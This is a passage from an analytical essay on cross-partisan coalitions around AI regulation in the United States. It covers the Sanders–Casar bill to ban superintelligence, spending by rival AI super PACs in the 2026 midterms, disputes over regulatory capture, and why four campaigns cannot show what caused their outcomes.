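A person could sign the declaration in good faith and still oppose the bill, because the bill's definitions are very broad and its ban is permanent. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some AI systems on sale in 2026 arguably meet that definition already. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a court would go by the text. The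 declaration's prohibition, unlike the bill's, would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

Some allies held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that his group preferred a more measured approach. Unexpectedly, support came from staff at the AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

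The day before Sanders and Casar released their bill to ban AI superintelligence, Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that "superintelligence" already had a meaning, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

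Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September and Casar the House version the next day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. The sponsors had asked Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won Congress. After the party took the House in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They would then need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

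### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the super PAC set up by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, began work in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wants light federal rules in place of state laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the group announced early on that it had $140 million committed.

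Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, run by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic and Dario Amodei are among its funders. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June 2026 with the stated aim of countering Leading the Future and similar groups.

Anthropic's money makes it harder for safety advocates to answer the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening regulators into writing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Bannon made much the same charge at the Pro-Human Assembly, where he said AI companies were using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel" and would keep the profits while leaving the public with the risks.

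Safety advocates reply that the rules they support are written to spare small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which suggests that these companies did not expect to profit from it. The Pro-Human Declaration has a clause against regulatory capture, and its organisers kept the industry out of the drafting.

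The reply works well against the claim that safety rules are a plot by the large AI companies as a group, because most of them opposed the rules. It works less well for Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and helped fund the candidates who favour more rules like it. Amodei may believe what he says about the danger, and the company might still gain from the rules.

A rule can also protect established companies that never asked for it. During the pause in Sanders's bill, OpenAI and Anthropic could apparently keep selling the models they had already released, while a newcomer could not train a model to compete with them. Sanders is no friend of either company, but the bill's drafters would still need to deal with this effect, perhaps by limiting what companies may charge during the pause or by keeping it short.

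### The November 2026 midterms

Both networks claimed success after the elections of 3 November. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter oversight | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
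| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers only competitive races and counts AI and cryptocurrency money together. The side those industries backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, spent $166 million, so White's result is mostly about crypto.

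The two AI networks fought hardest in June, in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him.

The victory cost Leading the Future financial support. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had given $25 million earlier in the year, backed out of a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs, facing a backlash from both parties, were changing their tactics.

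By the autumn, both networks had largely withdrawn from direct support for general-election candidates, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The main exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham's seat. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

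Public First's best results were the elections of Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in the Democratic primary. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost. But Public First's affiliate backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News.

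Graham's defeat is poor evidence about AI, because Democrats won almost every competitive race. Carson read it as proof that supporting data centres cannot help a politician, but it might equally have reflected a bad year for Republicans. An NBC exit poll found that two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. These results are better evidence that voters had turned against the industry, though they don't show that voters had chosen the safety advocates' remedies.

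Money did not reliably buy support on policy either. Leading the Future's allies spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state regulation that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, says he wants federal guardrails.

### How partners spoke of each other

The alliances brought together people's votes and signatures more clearly than they changed how people talked. Bannon told the assembly that there were no harder partisans than himself and Sanders, and that they had to rise above partisanship. This is friendlier than their usual language, but he was using Sanders's presence to show how serious the danger was, and he gave no sign that his opinion of socialism had improved. Sanders called AI regulation "as American as apple pie". He also called Trump's ignorance of the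 subject embarrassing, minutes before one of Trump's best-known supporters took the stage.

Bannon also made a point of telling the room "We're not doomers", a label that much of Silicon Valley applies to the organisation hosting him. He could accept his hosts' platform and their signatories while making sure his own followers did not mistake him for one of them.

Attitudes are most likely to have changed at the New Orleans meeting. People from hostile groups worked together on a shared task, and no side was supposed to have the upper hand. These are some of the conditions Allport thought necessary for contact to reduce prejudice. Allen's surprise at how quickly they agreed is consistent with such a change, but this is one person's recollection, and he had chosen to attend and later promoted the cause. Nobody asked the 90 participants what they thought of one another before they arrived or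 six months later.

Relations with the ethics critics show no general improvement. Whittaker signed a document that contains safety advocates' demands, which she could do without retracting her remarks about ghost stories. Bender and Hanna mocked Sanders both before and after the assembly.

### Blocking a measure and writing one

The broadest of these coalitions lasted long enough to remove a clause from a budget bill. Members of a coalition formed to stop something don't need to agree on anything else, and each can oppose it for their own reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, an ally of musicians, and the safety advocates from Berkeley never had to discuss what a good AI law would contain. The same was true of SB 1047's opponents. Open-source developers, venture capitalists and Nancy Pelosi disagreed about a great deal, but the veto gave them all what they wanted.

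A coalition that wants a new law has to choose a threshold, a penalty and an enforcer, and each choice may put off a possible partner. The Alliance for Secure AI shared Sanders's concern about superintelligence but did not endorse his ban. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted such difficulties in the spring. Some opponents of the industry fear extinction, while others regard that fear as industry hype. Campaigners against data centres often talk about water use, a concern that some safety advocates and the newsletter consider greatly exaggerated. Local activists may also stop campaigning once they have blocked the data centre in their neighbourhood.

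However, blocking a bill in American politics is easier than passing one, whether or not a coalition is united. A federal bill has to get through two chambers and past the president, and its opponents need to win only once. Leading the Future benefits from this as much as anyone. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates after the midterms that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The contrast between the 99–1 vote and the stalled superintelligence bill may therefore reflect the rules of Congress more than any weakness in the alliance.

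SB 53 is the only one of the four cases in which people with different fears managed to write a law. They worked in a state where one party controls the government, they had an earlier failure to learn from, and their text required companies to disclose information but prohibited little. If passing a law means settling for disclosure, safety advocates have to decide whether that is enough when they believe the companies might build something nobody can control.

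### New opponents

Each success seems to have drawn in new opponents. The donors behind Leading the Future started it within two months of the Senate vote. Public First and Guardrails Alliance organised in response, and the defeat of Bores then brought more safety advocates into electoral politics. The timing suggests a cycle, but the accelerationists already had plenty of money and a friendly White House, and might have set up a super PAC even if the moratorium had passed.

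The alliance between left and right also gave critics a new line of attack. Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, a polemic from the right, attacked the panel Sanders had hosted with Max Tegmark, which included two Chinese experts with links to their government. It grouped Sanders, Tegmark, Bannon and Chinese officials together as people who all wanted to halt American progress. A few months later Bannon was demanding that America cut off China's AI industry altogether, which Beijing does not want. Careful wording would not have protected Bannon from the comparison, since his critics were reacting to his allies.

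Ethics critics made the reverse complaint. Bender and her co-authors thought that Bannon's presence made the coalition look worse, and that Sanders's made it more dangerous because people on the left trust him. A partner who reassures one audience may put off another. Safety advocates gained a hearing among Bannon's followers but gave some potential allies on audits or workers' rights another reason to stay away.

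### Why four cases cannot settle cause

Famous campaigns make alliances look easier to form than they are, because coalitions that fall apart early publish no declaration and are forgotten. These four campaigns also differed in their targets, institutions and leaders. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the text became narrower, Anthropic moved from lukewarm support to an endorsement, Li went from opponent to adviser, and Newsom gained a report from his own experts to rely on. Any of these changes could explain why he signed the second bill, while the breadth of the coalition hardly changed.

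Events outside the campaigns matter just as much. The assembly took place during the most intense week of public alarm about AI to date. Sanders might have introduced the same bill and had the same reception even if Bannon had not taken part.

A better test would start from all the AI bills introduced in state legislatures, about a thousand in 2025 alone. Researchers could compare bills on similar subjects in the same legislature, some backed by several camps and others by only one, and see which passed and how much of the original text survived. Sponsors would still choose which bills to build broad coalitions for, and might choose those they already expected to pass, but a few hundred comparisons would be much stronger evidence than four.

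The four cases are closer to successive stages of one campaign than to independent tests of the same idea. The Future of Life Institute organised two of them, Bannon took part in three, and Blackburn, who brought down the moratorium, spoke at the assembly a year later.
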